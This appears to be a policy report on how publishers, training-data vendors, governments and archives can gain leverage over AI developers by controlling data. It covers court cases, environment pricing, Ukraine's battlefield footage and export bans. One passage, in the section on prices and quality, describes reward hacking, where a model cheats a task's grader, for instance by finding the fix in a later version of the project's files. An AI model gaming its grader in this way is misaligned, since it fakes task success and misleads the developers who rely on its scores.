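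A book's inclusion in Books3 raised accuracy by 23% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21% for GPT-4o, and 7% to 9% for Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama with 70 billion weights. The Llama with 8 billion weights showed no gain. These are relative gains on low scores, and GPT-4o's 21% was only 2.3 percentage points. The effect was larger for less popular books, probably because the web has fewer summaries and quotations from them. Jia and Nagaraj conclude that holders of unusual material should have more bargaining power.

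In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, the law professor Matthew Sag calls the result an artefact of the method and of a very narrow definition of performance. Remembering a character's name is different from writing or reasoning well, and Jia and Nagaraj acknowledge that their test is narrow. Publication dates may also affect the result in other ways, since a recent book has had less time to attract discussion online. Jia and Nagaraj allowed for reviews on the book site Goodreads, but that removes only part of this problem. Their study is better evidence that models learn details from particular books than that those details are worth much to a developer.

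### One book and all books

Meta put a much lower value on books in Kadrey v. Meta, a lawsuit brought by authors that Meta won on fair use. An expert witness for Meta said that a single book changed its model's scores on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, "a meaningless change no different from noise". In a 2025 blog post, Vincent, the lead author of *Data Leverage*, quotes this claim from a Vanity Fair article. He agrees with the AI researcher Lucas Beyer that such a number means little without details like the model's size, the benchmarks used and how much results vary between training runs.

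Two training runs on the same text give slightly different scores, because chance affects the starting weights and the order of the documents. Suppose the 196,000 books in Books3 together raised a score by 5 points. The average book would then add about 0.000026 points. If scores typically varied by half a point between runs, researchers would need about 3 billion runs with a book and 3 billion without it to detect the difference reliably. An experiment on one book will therefore detect no effect, whether books as a whole are useless or very valuable. Multiplying 0.06% by the number of books doesn't measure their combined value either, since it would imply an improvement of more than 11,000%.

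Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) argues that a market cannot form because each book has negligible value. Authors usually keep the relevant rights, so a developer would need hundreds of thousands or even millions of separate negotiations. Meta approached publishers in 2022 and 2023, but told the court that they lacked the rights, had too few suitable titles or wanted too much money. According to an internal document it quoted, no reasonable licensing budget could buy the tens of trillions of good tokens an advanced model needs.

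Meta's internal documents also suggest that it valued books in bulk. The plaintiffs' lawyers say in *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that Meta first downloaded books from LibGen, a pirate library, to see whether books were useful enough to license. dev.ua's *Court documents reveal Meta's secret experiments in AI training* describes ablations in which Meta replaced some of its training data with LibGen books. In June 2024, Meta planned to license 10% to 20% of the text for Llama 4. Judge Chhabria accepted that models "work better if they are trained on more high-quality material", according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025).

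Each side had legal reasons for the measure of value it chose. Meta wanted to show that there was no market for the authors' books. Someone at Meta had warned in an internal message, which the authors' lawyers cite, that licensing even one book would weaken its fair use defence. The authors wanted payment for their books, but they also argued that Meta did not need pirated books, since it had built models without LibGen.

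Even if books are valuable together, separate negotiations fail for two reasons. First, each contract costs too much. If a developer would gain $100 million from all 196,000 books, the average is about $510 a book, so a contract that takes $1,000 of staff time is not worth signing. Second, the books overlap, so once most authors have signed, the developer loses nothing noticeable by refusing the next one, and that author must accept almost any price. Every author faces the same problem, so the total paid could be far below $100 million.

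Publishers can reduce both problems. Jia and Nagaraj report that Books3 includes more than 30,000 titles from Penguin Random House, 14,000 from HarperCollins and 7,000 from Macmillan. Three contracts could therefore cover about a quarter of the collection if the publishers obtained their authors' consent. The authors' lawyers argue that publishers can obtain it, and HarperCollins did for its Microsoft deal.

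Vincent thinks the 0.06% figure is relevant only if every author bargains alone. He considers it just as unrealistic for all the world's writers to act as one and claim credit for a model's entire performance. He suggests measuring the value of data at the levels in between: firms, groups of firms and whole economic sectors. The right size for a group is the largest at which its members can coordinate, and no experiment can determine that size.

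Even a large publisher has to offer something the developer lacks. According to the authors' lawyers, Meta planned in 2024 to compare publishers' catalogues with its pirated books and approach only the publishers with the most titles it lacked. A publisher whose whole list was already on a pirate site could sell only legal permission. At $5,000 a title, the price in HarperCollins's deal with Microsoft, permission for all of Books3 would cost about $980 million.

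### From small models to frontier models

The ablation studies used models with at most 7 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens of training text. Frontier developers use several times as much text and much larger models, and this difference in scale has some effects that increase the loss from withholding a collection and others that reduce it.

More text should make any one collection easier to replace, as the Norwegian experiment with Mistral 7B suggests. Fan and colleagues also found that the effect of opt-outs on their factual tests shrank with longer training. A frontier developer can fill gaps with synthetic data too, as Nvidia did for law.

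Larger models, however, can remember rare facts that small ones never learn. Books3 helped the larger Llama in Jia and Nagaraj's study but not the smaller one. Fan and colleagues used a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, to help write 1,000 four-option questions about New York Times articles, on which guessing would score 25%. Their small model scored 28.9% when its training text included the blocked sites and 27.5% when it did not, so it had barely learned the material either way. GPT-4o scored 89.8%. Some of the questions may be easy to guess, but a small model that knows so little can't show how much a frontier model would lose. Fan and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to test reasoning in maths and science, so the lack of a measurable loss there is not evidence that scientific publishers have little to offer.

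The Norwegian results are the best evidence here on less common languages. Newspapers helped the model most, and a country's publishers may hold much of the good text in its language. But frontier developers already have multilingual models to build on, and losing that text would mainly affect their business in that country. If the country is small, avoiding the loss could be worth a modest fee to a developer, but probably not costly changes to how it tests or releases a model elsewhere.

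Developers also know more than sellers about what data is worth. They can run ablations on their own models and keep the results private, as Meta did. A publisher can't run the same experiment, so it may ask too little for a valuable collection or reject a fair price for an ordinary one.

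## Do sellers of expert-made training data have more leverage than publishers?

A frontier developer can probably lose any one publisher's archive without much harm to its model. But post-training requires material that nobody has published, such as graded tasks written by accountants, lawyers and programmers. Vendors like Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI organise this work and sell the results. As a group, they have more leverage than publishers because developers need new tasks for each new model. Most individual vendors are still in a weak position, since they depend on a few customers who can buy from other vendors.

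### How a model learns in a training environment

A training environment combines software that a model can operate with tasks to do in it. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment makers and AI developers for Epoch AI in January 2026, give the example of a copy of Excel. In one task, the model gets a table of raw data and has to summarize revenue by region, and a program called a grader compares the result with a correct solution. One copy of Excel can be used for hundreds of tasks. When a simple program can't check the answer, another model can grade it against a rubric, a list of criteria that an expert usually writes.

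The model attempts each task many times, and the attempts differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. In a simplified version of the method, the training program subtracts the average score from each attempt's score, then adjusts the weights to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. Suppose 2 of 64 attempts succeed and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is about 0.03, so each success counts as +0.97 and each failure as −0.03. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing.

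A useful task is hard for the model but possible. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one said a developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Tasks therefore become less useful as models improve. Developers also test the trained model, see what it still can't do and order more data to fill the gaps (Dagher 2026, *America Must Protect Its Training Data*).

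The simulated software lasts longer than the tasks. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites, and developers can reuse such copies for later models. A vendor's future income therefore depends on supplying new tasks and simulated workplaces.

### Prices and quality

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 per task, though a few rare tasks reached $20,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a faithful copy of a complex product like the messaging service Slack can cost about $300,000. Wages make up much of a task's price. Lawyers can earn up to $400 an hour for this work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, a task that takes a lawyer five hours costs $2,000 before the vendor adds its own charges.

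Developers pay for quality because a bad task wastes computing power. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task in training. Suppose one vendor charges $500 a task and 40% of its tasks are broken, while another charges $2,000 and only 10% are broken. If the developer discovers the faults only after training, each working task costs it about $4,800 from the cheap vendor and $4,900 from the expensive one. The careful vendor can therefore charge four times as much. Its advantage is even larger than these figures suggest, because a broken task can also teach the model something harmful. Auriel Wright, a former Google researcher whom Dagher quotes, says that researchers don't want broken environments "because they will make our models worse".

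The most common fault is a grader that the model can cheat, and researchers call this cheating reward hacking. In a programming task, for example, the model may find the fix in a later version of the project's files. Vendors have to revise tasks many times to close such loopholes. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Some contractors secretly use AI models to write their answers.

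Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, so a vendor that refuses to sell exclusive rights needs four or five customers for the same product to earn as much. Few vendors have that many, but developers will pay the premium to keep good tasks from their rivals. A publisher's threat to sell its archive to a competitor is weaker, because the competitor often has most of that text already.

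### Revenue compared with computing costs

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. The research firm Sacra estimates that its annual sales rate had reached $3 billion by the end of October. Both figures include the money Mercor pays its contractors, which is about two thirds of its revenue according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Surge AI earned $1.4 billion in 2025, according to Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*.

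According to *Feeding the machine*, an article in The Verge, nobody has good statistics on how much developers spend on such data in total. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026 at about $19 billion. In June, Mercor's sales to all makers of foundation models (general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude) were running at about $1.8 billion a year, less than a tenth of OpenAI's projected computing spending.

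The data can be valuable despite this gap. Barber and Denain argue that without good and varied tasks, a developer would waste much of the computing power it spends on reinforcement learning. OpenAI could afford to pay several times the current price, and would have to if only one company could supply the tasks, but the price stays down because developers have other ways to get them.

### Can a developer do without a vendor?

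Dagher makes the best case that developers can't replace these sellers. He cites an industry count in which four US companies hold more than 75% of the market, and argues that years of working with developers have given these companies know-how that is too costly to replace. He wants the US government to bar sales to Chinese developers, so he has a reason to stress how scarce the product is, but the interviews support him on quality.

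Mercor's growth also supports his view. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that Mercor lost its business with Meta because of a security breach in March 2026, and that Meta had still not resumed work in July. Mercor's annual sales rate nevertheless rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $2 billion in June, so the company does not depend on any single customer.

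Mercor still depends on its customers as a group. About 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from makers of foundation models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Unlike News Corp, it could not survive without its AI contracts. Its gross margin was 33% in the second quarter, which leaves it little room to give up income in exchange for a promise about safety.

Developers also encourage competition among vendors. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. They believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen of them, is often a new vendor's first customer, and wants many suppliers so that the product becomes a commodity. Anthropic also makes vendors build to its own technical standards in most fields, which should make vendors easier to swap. Investors help pay for this competition.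 Osawa reports in *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* that a Chinese rival to Surge reached that valuation on only $30 million in orders.

Some developers make the data themselves, which avoids paying the vendor's margin and keeps their plans secret. OpenAI is building its own team to manage human experts, and xAI has hired "AI tutors" since it was founded. Doing the work in-house can be unpopular with staff. Meta assigned elite engineers to label data, and *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes open revolt in the 6,500-person Applied AI unit.

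Programming tasks are the easiest to produce without a vendor. SWE-rebench, an automated project, started with 450,000 proposed code changes from public software projects and kept those with tests that failed before the change and passed after it. That left 21,336 tasks. Buying that many from vendors would cost between $4 million and $43 million at the prices Barber and Denain report. DeepSeek trained one of its models on 24,667 tasks taken from GitHub. This method doesn't work for tax returns or medical diagnoses, because nobody publishes millions of them with automatic tests attached. Vendors therefore have more bargaining power in those fields.

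Vendors are trying to rely less on frontier developers. Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a $20 billion valuation, partly to sell its services to ordinary companies (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). It expects foundation-model makers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. It also plans to open an office in Asia to find more buyers, including Chinese developers (Osawa, *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*). If these plans succeed, Mercor will find it easier to refuse a frontier developer's terms.

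### What happened when Scale AI's customers left

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, then one of the largest vendors of training data, for about $14 billion and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang. Google was Scale's biggest customer and accounted for about $150 million of its $870 million revenue in 2024, according to Verdict. Google planned to spend about $200 million in 2025, but within days of the news it was preparing to leave and had talked to several of Scale's rivals, according to Reuters' *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025).

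By 19 June, OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). But Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and heise online's *After Meta entry* relays a report that OpenAI had decided to cut back months earlier. Google is therefore the better test of how quickly a large customer can leave.

A month after its deal with Meta, Scale cut 14% of its staff and stopped working with 500 contractors, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI to cut 14% of staff following Meta investment*. Its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, blamed excessive hiring and shifts in demand. By November, Scale's website no longer listed OpenAI, Google or xAI as customers, as CNBC's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025) noted. Surge sought up to $1 billion from investors while Scale's customers were leaving, according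 to OODA Loop's *Scale AI’s bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion*.

Scale survived the departures. Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) reports revenue of just under $1 billion in 2025 and describes a shift towards building AI applications for large companies and government. Scale's finance chief told CNBC that the data business had grown every month since the deal, though the departures may have lowered the level it grew from. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scale cut dozens more jobs in December 2026 in the team that serves frontier developers. The article still names OpenAI and Google among the developers that the team helps, so they may not have left completely.

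The episode is strong evidence that developers can replace even a leading vendor within months. It is weaker evidence about the leverage of vendors as a group, because the work went to other vendors. Scale also built its business on labelled data, which is probably easier to buy elsewhere than a complicated simulated workplace.

Kourabi and Patel say that developers left so that Meta would not see which data they wanted most, since those orders reveal what a developer's next model is meant to do. The same worry about leaks would make it hard for a vendor to set conditions on a customer's conduct. To check that a customer was keeping a promise about safety, the vendor would need to know more about the customer's unreleased models, and the customer could choose a vendor that asks fewer questions.

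### Companies that hold records of real work

Banks, hospitals and software firms have records of how people do their jobs, which environment makers try to imitate. Many don't want to share them. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said at a conference in 2025 that Goldman Sachs might not love the idea of models that can automate its business. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* (Zeff, 2025) describes getting around this by hiring companies' former employees. For one set of tests, Mercor had 256 professionals, including former bankers from Morgan Stanley and Citigroup, build simulated firms with internal files and working software.

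Former employees can explain how a bank generally values companies, but they can't supply its client records, and their knowledge goes out of date. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) distinguishes knowing how a task is done from knowing how a particular company does it. A developer mostly needs the general knowledge to build a capable model, so one bank's refusal does it little harm. It needs a company's own rules and files when it wants to sell that company an agent, and the company, as a customer, can then set terms on how the developer uses its data.

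Medical records may be harder to replace. Vendors can imitate hospital software and hire doctors to write cases, but an invented case doesn't show what happened to a real patient after an unusual treatment.

Software companies have more direct control over access. Google has tightened the limits on scraping products such as Gmail, which makes them harder to copy. But a developer can still pay about $300,000 for a good imitation of a complex product, which limits what the product's owner can charge for permission to train on the original. Some software companies work with AI developers instead. Anthropic works with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI works with the shopping platform Shopify, though the companies have not disclosed whether these partnerships include building training tasks.

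An imitation of a service doesn't help once the agent has to use the real one. Amazon blocked most AI agents from its shop and sued Perplexity over Perplexity's shopping tool. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was negotiating for access, and that the terms might depend on OpenAI's use of Amazon's cloud and chips. This is the clearest case here of a company seeking something other than money or credit in return for access, but the condition would serve Amazon's business and has nothing to do with safety.

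Companies can also keep their records and use them to train their own models. Foody advises businesses to post-train an open model, whose weights anyone can download, on their own work for a fraction of what a frontier developer spends. A bank that does this gets much of the benefit of its records without handing them to OpenAI or Anthropic, so it can ask a higher price if either wants to buy them.

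Employees sometimes object even when the developer owns the records. In June 2026, Meta paused a programme that collected data on its own staff's work to train AI, after a backlash over privacy, according to IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026). Meta's employees could at least complain to the company building the model. A lawyer hired for a few weeks through Mercor has less influence, because Mercor can turn to other experts in its network, which it says has more than five million.

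## What can governments and public institutions obtain by controlling data?

A vendor of training tasks has little leverage over a frontier developer that can buy similar tasks from a rival. Some governments are in a stronger position because they hold records that nobody else can produce. Ukraine's footage of its war with Russia is the clearest example, and since March 2026 Ukraine has offered allies access to it in return for help with weapons and research. But its announced partners are defence ministries and smaller technology firms, so its success is only weak evidence that a state could influence a company like OpenAI.

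### How Ukraine shares its battlefield footage

Drones cause more casualties than any other weapon on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and they record video as they fly. *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data* (Macaulay, 2026) cites an estimate by Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, that Ukraine had collected about 2 million hours of battlefield video by late 2024. People with combat experience label the footage by marking the tanks, guns or drones in a frame. The labelled collection contained 5 million frames in August 2026, according to *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Most of the frames came from DELTA, the military's battle management system.

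Computer vision models learn from these labels to recognise and locate objects in new footage. A drone carrying such a model can keep following a tank after Russian jamming cuts the drone's radio link to its pilot. The ministry says its own models detect 70% of enemy targets in real time. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, cautions that nobody outside the system has audited the ministry's numbers.

On 12 March 2026 the Ukrainian government adopted Resolution No. 310, which lets Ukrainian companies and allied countries train their own models on this material. *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a summary by the law firm Asters, explains the procedure. A company sends the defence ministry a proposal with evidence that it has no links to Russia and is not under sanctions, and the ministry has 30 days to review it. If the ministry approves, the two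 sides sign a non-exclusive agreement that sets the duration, territory, confidentiality rules and compliance monitoring. Ukrainian companies pay nothing for the rights. Foreign defence ministries get access through a treaty or a separate agreement.

The company then trains its model on the ministry's platform, Avengers Labs, without direct access to the database behind it. The resolution forbids copying or extracting the footage. According to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, British companies work inside a secure perimeter, and the ministry anonymises the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting.

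The ministry can also give each company only the data its project needs. A Ukrainian specialist told CEPA, an American think tank, that a company building a drone to intercept Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia uses, needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds from different angles and none of trenches.

These rules keep a partner from building its own archive or passing the footage to others, but they can't remove what the partner's model has learned from the footage, which stays in the model's weights after access ends. A targeting model is also useful only if it can run on a drone, away from the ministry's servers.

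Ukraine keeps its leverage over partners because its footage goes out of date quickly. Russian crews add cages, improvised armour and camouflage to their vehicles, and a model trained on older pictures may not recognise a modified tank. guywj expects a model trained on footage from 2023 to be much less useful under the electronic warfare conditions of 2025. A partner that wants an up-to-date model must therefore return for new data, and a single centre within the defence ministry controls access to it.

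### What Ukraine has received in return

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister in March, said the country wanted faster progress on autonomous weapons and new technology for the front, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. Macaulay noted at the time that it was unclear how Ukraine would charge for access.

Britain became the first foreign country to gain access to Avengers Labs, under a partnership signed on 24 August. Britain promises Ukraine the support of its universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. Three British start-ups are running pilot projects. One uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cable into a sensor that detects intruders at military bases, and another explores low-power AI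 chips for drones.

Britain also allowed the missile maker MBDA to release classified information about the British parts of the SCALP cruise missile, so that Ukraine can assemble the weapon itself. DroneXL treats this as part of what Britain gave in exchange for the data. The British government announced the two decisions together but did not say that one was in exchange for the other. If DroneXL is right, Ukraine used data to obtain something it could not simply have bought.

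The two governments also signed a *Joint Declaration of Intent*, which creates no legal obligations. They agreed to respect each other's sovereignty over data and to work on "joint assurance", which normally means checking that a system behaves as intended. The joint assurance commitment comes closer to a conduct condition than anything in the publishers' deals, but the declaration sets no standard a system must meet, and it concerns military systems the two countries develop together.

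Britain and Denmark later became partners too. In September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, especially drones that still work when communications or satellite navigation fail. Denmark joined in November with a letter of intent and a plan for a joint working group, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). B.T.'s *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026) reports that Danish and Ukrainian specialists will develop models that both armed forces can use.

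Germany had agreed to a similar partnership, built on DELTA, in April. The United States signed a statement in July about testing and producing Ukrainian drones, but by late August it had no data agreement, according to DroneXL. Ukraine's most urgent aim is to keep American military support, so the lack of an American data deal is important.

### How far Ukraine's leverage reaches

*Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) makes the best case for Ukraine's approach. It considers countries such as France, India and Japan, which can't afford to build frontier models and will depend on American or Chinese ones. A foreign provider can switch off access at any time, and a country can't stockpile AI the way it stockpiles oil. Such countries therefore need to control something that the AI powers want and can't easily produce.

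Ukraine's combat footage records a conventional war full of drones, the kind that worries the Pentagon most. The United States and Israel have combat data of their own, but it comes mostly from overhead surveillance and from fighting much weaker opponents. American warships also generate about 150 terabytes of sensor data a day, but the navy captures only a tiny share of it.

Steckler and Winter-Levy think the design of the deal matters as much as the data. A country that depends on its partner can't credibly threaten to cut it off, because doing so would hurt the country more than the partner. Ukraine can instead make its data part of a continuing relationship, so that a partner that leaves loses the supply of new footage. This modest leverage helps Ukraine keep its partners and could help it win access to advanced AI systems, but it doesn't let Ukraine dictate terms.

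Ukraine's leverage from its battlefield data has several limits. The data loses value when the character of war changes, and synthetic data is improving quickly. If Ukraine restricts access too tightly, its partners may invest in alternatives. The end of the war would also stop the flow of new combat footage, leaving an ageing archive.

It is less certain that a frontier developer needs this footage. Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that a lack of combat data also limits large language models, which armies increasingly use to rank targets and support decisions. But the labelled frames are most directly useful for image recognition on drones. A developer without them might lose some military business, but its general-purpose model would probably change very little.

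Ukraine also has little reason to use its bargaining power to demand caution. It is under attack and wants better weapons quickly, and a long safety test would delay the benefit it is trading its data for. The entry rules that Asters and the ministry describe cover sanctions, secrecy and links to Russia. However, Mariarosaria Taddeo of Oxford University warns that mishandling responsibility for autonomous strikes could have "catastrophic" results, and DroneXL describes a Russian AI drone that chose a petrol station as its target in July and killed three civilians.

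### Health records and protein structures

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has some of the same advantages as Ukraine's defence ministry. The NHS generates new records constantly, one institution has legal custody of them, and the population is large enough to help answer almost any clinical question. guywj adds that the United States can't build an equivalent, because it has no centralised national health service. The NHS would first have to combine its records into one well-organised collection, which may be politically difficult.

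Health records also go out of date much more slowly than battlefield footage. Suppose a model trained on fresh data is worth $10 million a year to its developer. If the model loses half its value in a year without new data, which is closer to the case of battlefield footage, the developer will pay up to $5 million to renew access. If it loses only 5%, which is closer to the case of health records, the developer will pay at most $500,000. So if the NHS sold a bulk copy of its records, it would have little to bargain with afterwards.

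guywj's remedy is to keep the training on NHS computers and to have the developer's system query live records. Someone treating a patient in Leeds needs that patient's latest blood test, and no earlier training run can supply it. A developer that sold such a system to British hospitals would depend on the NHS for both its data and its revenue. guywj also wants Britain to control the intellectual property in any tools that result, which he says its existing contract with the American software company Palantir does not allow.

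The Protein Data Bank is a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and scientists around the world have been adding to it since 1971. DeepMind, now part of Google, used it to train AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Few collections have been as valuable to AI, but DeepMind could use it without accepting any condition on how it built its models, because the archive was open to everyone.

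According to guywj, a government probably could not have built such an archive and kept it closed. Scientists are willing to contribute and label their results if the collection will be open, and it becomes very useful only when many countries take part. Ukraine does not face this trade-off. Its soldiers produce footage as part of their duties, so the state doesn't need to promise openness to get it.

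The same trade-off would affect attempts to collect "dark data", the failed experiments and negative results that scientists never publish. A country could build a continuing supply by changing how it rewards research, but it would still have to gather the data from thousands of laboratories, whose staff would probably resist if the government treated their work as a private national asset.

Industrial data has no norm of openness, but it raises similar difficulties. Steckler and Winter-Levy suggest that sensor readings from German and Japanese manufacturers could help train robots, and that these countries could trade the readings for access to AI. guywj thinks the United States and China could collect similar readings themselves if they wanted to. Germany and Japan would also have to coordinate the many owners of their factory data.

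Governments also own scientific data that they haven't made public. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to train AI models for science on federal datasets, with private companies among the partners. In the executive order, he told the Department of Energy to set cybersecurity standards for outside partners, vet the platform's users, and make partners comply with rules on classified information, privacy and exports. These terms protect the government's data from theft and misuse, but they also mean that a company has to satisfy the department before it can use the platform.

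### Keeping data from a rival country

A government can also try to slow a rival by denying it data, as the United States already does with Americans' personal information. President Biden declared in February 2024 that China and other "countries of concern" threatened national security by acquiring such data in bulk. By April 2025 the Justice Department had written a rule, the Data Security Program, that imposes civil and criminal penalties on brokers that sell Americans' location or genetic data in bulk to Chinese companies.

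Dagher points out that the rule does little to restrict the data that now matters most to AI developers. The rule excludes data that does not relate to an individual, including trade secrets, so a vendor can sell a Chinese developer a simulated office or a set of graded accounting tasks. He cites a report that the six leading Chinese developers together spend more than $500 million a year with American data companies. He also quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which wrote that buying Surge AI's environments "played a huge part" in improving models from the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai.

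Dagher's proposal, published in September 2026, would extend the existing rule to expert-made training data. The president would declare a national emergency over the supply of AI development services to countries of concern, and the Justice Department would list the developers and types of data that the rule covers. Vendors could not sell to a listed Chinese developer at all. Before selling to anyone else, a vendor would have to find out who owned the customer and what the data would train, and it would be liable if it ignored obvious warning signs.

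Dagher frames the rule around services because the First Amendment protects the publication of information and the Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials" from the president's emergency economic powers. He argues that a vendor that builds tasks to a customer's specification is selling a service, and that the current rule treats sales of personal data the same way. Datasets open to the public would remain exempt.

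Dagher argues that a ban could work despite the usual objection that data is too easy to copy, because the vendors have only a handful of well-known customers. That makes their sales easier to check than those of a chatbot with millions of users. The vendors also employ tens of thousands of contractors, and existing law rewards people who report violations. He accepts that some data would still reach China, as some chips do, and aims only to raise the cost of getting it.

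The evidence is mixed on how much a ban would raise that cost. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese developers in spring 2026, found "almost no data industry" there comparable to America's. A co-founder of Z.ai has complained that China's good data is "fragmented and scattered". But DeepSeek built thousands of programming tasks from public code, and investors have valued one Chinese rival to Surge at $1 billion. A ban would give Chinese vendors hundreds of millions of dollars in new demand and could help them catch up. It would also make American vendors more dependent on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and so less able to refuse their terms.

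A permanent ban gives a Chinese developer no reason to change its conduct, because the ban applies whatever the developer does. To obtain a safety promise in exchange for data, the United States would have to offer to lift the ban for developers that complied. Dagher aims to slow China's progress, and his proposal includes no such offer.

China may introduce restrictions of its own. Its commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, about limiting transfers of their key training data abroad. Dagher takes this as a sign that Beijing regards such data as a strategic asset.

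### Distillation as a way round a ban

A developer that can't buy expert-made data can get part of its benefit through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions or tasks, saves the answers, sometimes with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to give similar answers. If OpenAI has paid accountants to build training tasks, some of what GPT learned from those tasks appears in its answers, which anyone with an account can collect.

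The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that Dagher cites, concludes that Chinese developers harvest the outputs of American models because their own data industry is immature. It adds that the practice saves them scarce computing power, because the American models generate the examples. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

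The two governments disagree about whether this is wrong. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, from November 2026, describes talks in July at which Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

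If the American official is right, a ban on selling training data would achieve little unless developers also blocked distillation. If the other two are right, the ban would still hinder Chinese developers somewhat, because distillation doesn't replace everything that a vendor sells. Saved answers from a stronger model give examples of good results, but not the simulated workplace and automatic grader that a model needs to practise on its own. Distillation also requires the stronger model to exist first, so a developer that relies on it tends to stay behind.

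Distillation weakens other data holders' leverage too. A publisher that licenses its archive to OpenAI and refuses DeepSeek can't prevent DeepSeek from learning some of the same facts from ChatGPT. The publisher has to rely on OpenAI to close suspicious accounts.

### Libraries, archives and universities

Libraries hold huge collections but often don't own the rights to them. The national library of the Netherlands, the KB, restricts commercial AI training on copyrighted works in its digital collections. GPT-NL, a Dutch language model with government backing, receives only public domain works from the KB, according to a correction in *Library and Archives 101*, an essay from Authors Alliance, a non-profit that promotes wide access to authors' work. The essay had first said that the KB made the copyrighted works available to GPT-NL. The KB apparently imposed the restriction because publishers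 and collecting societies demanded it. The power to refuse therefore belongs mostly to the rights holders.

In June 2025, Harvard's library openly released nearly a million public-domain books as a dataset for AI training. They contain about 242 billion tokens, equal to a little over 1% of an 18-trillion-token training set. Because the books are out of copyright, Harvard could control access only by withholding its scans, and it gave up that control by releasing them.

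Some archivists want much more control. The University of Virginia's Archival AI Protocol, a standard for archives, sets out the rule "No access without control". It bars AI systems that can't cite their sources from using the material. Archives may seek payment or a share of the benefits, and they claim a "Right to Stop", which lets them order a developer to stop using the material and destroy a model already trained on it. The protocol does not apply to works in the public domain.

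The power to order a model's destruction is one of the strongest conduct conditions that any data holder has proposed, and a frontier developer would almost certainly refuse it. Suppose an archive would add $1 million to the value of a model that cost $500 million to train. If the developer thought there was even a 1% chance that the archive would order the model's destruction, the expected loss would be $5 million, so it would train without the archive.

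The Authors Alliance essay calls this kind of control a false promise. Researchers can estimate how much a training document influenced a particular answer, but they can't trace the answer to an exact source. Requiring exact attribution for training therefore amounts to a complete ban on training in practice. The protocol already contains a workable alternative, which is to let AI systems retrieve documents from the archive and link to them.

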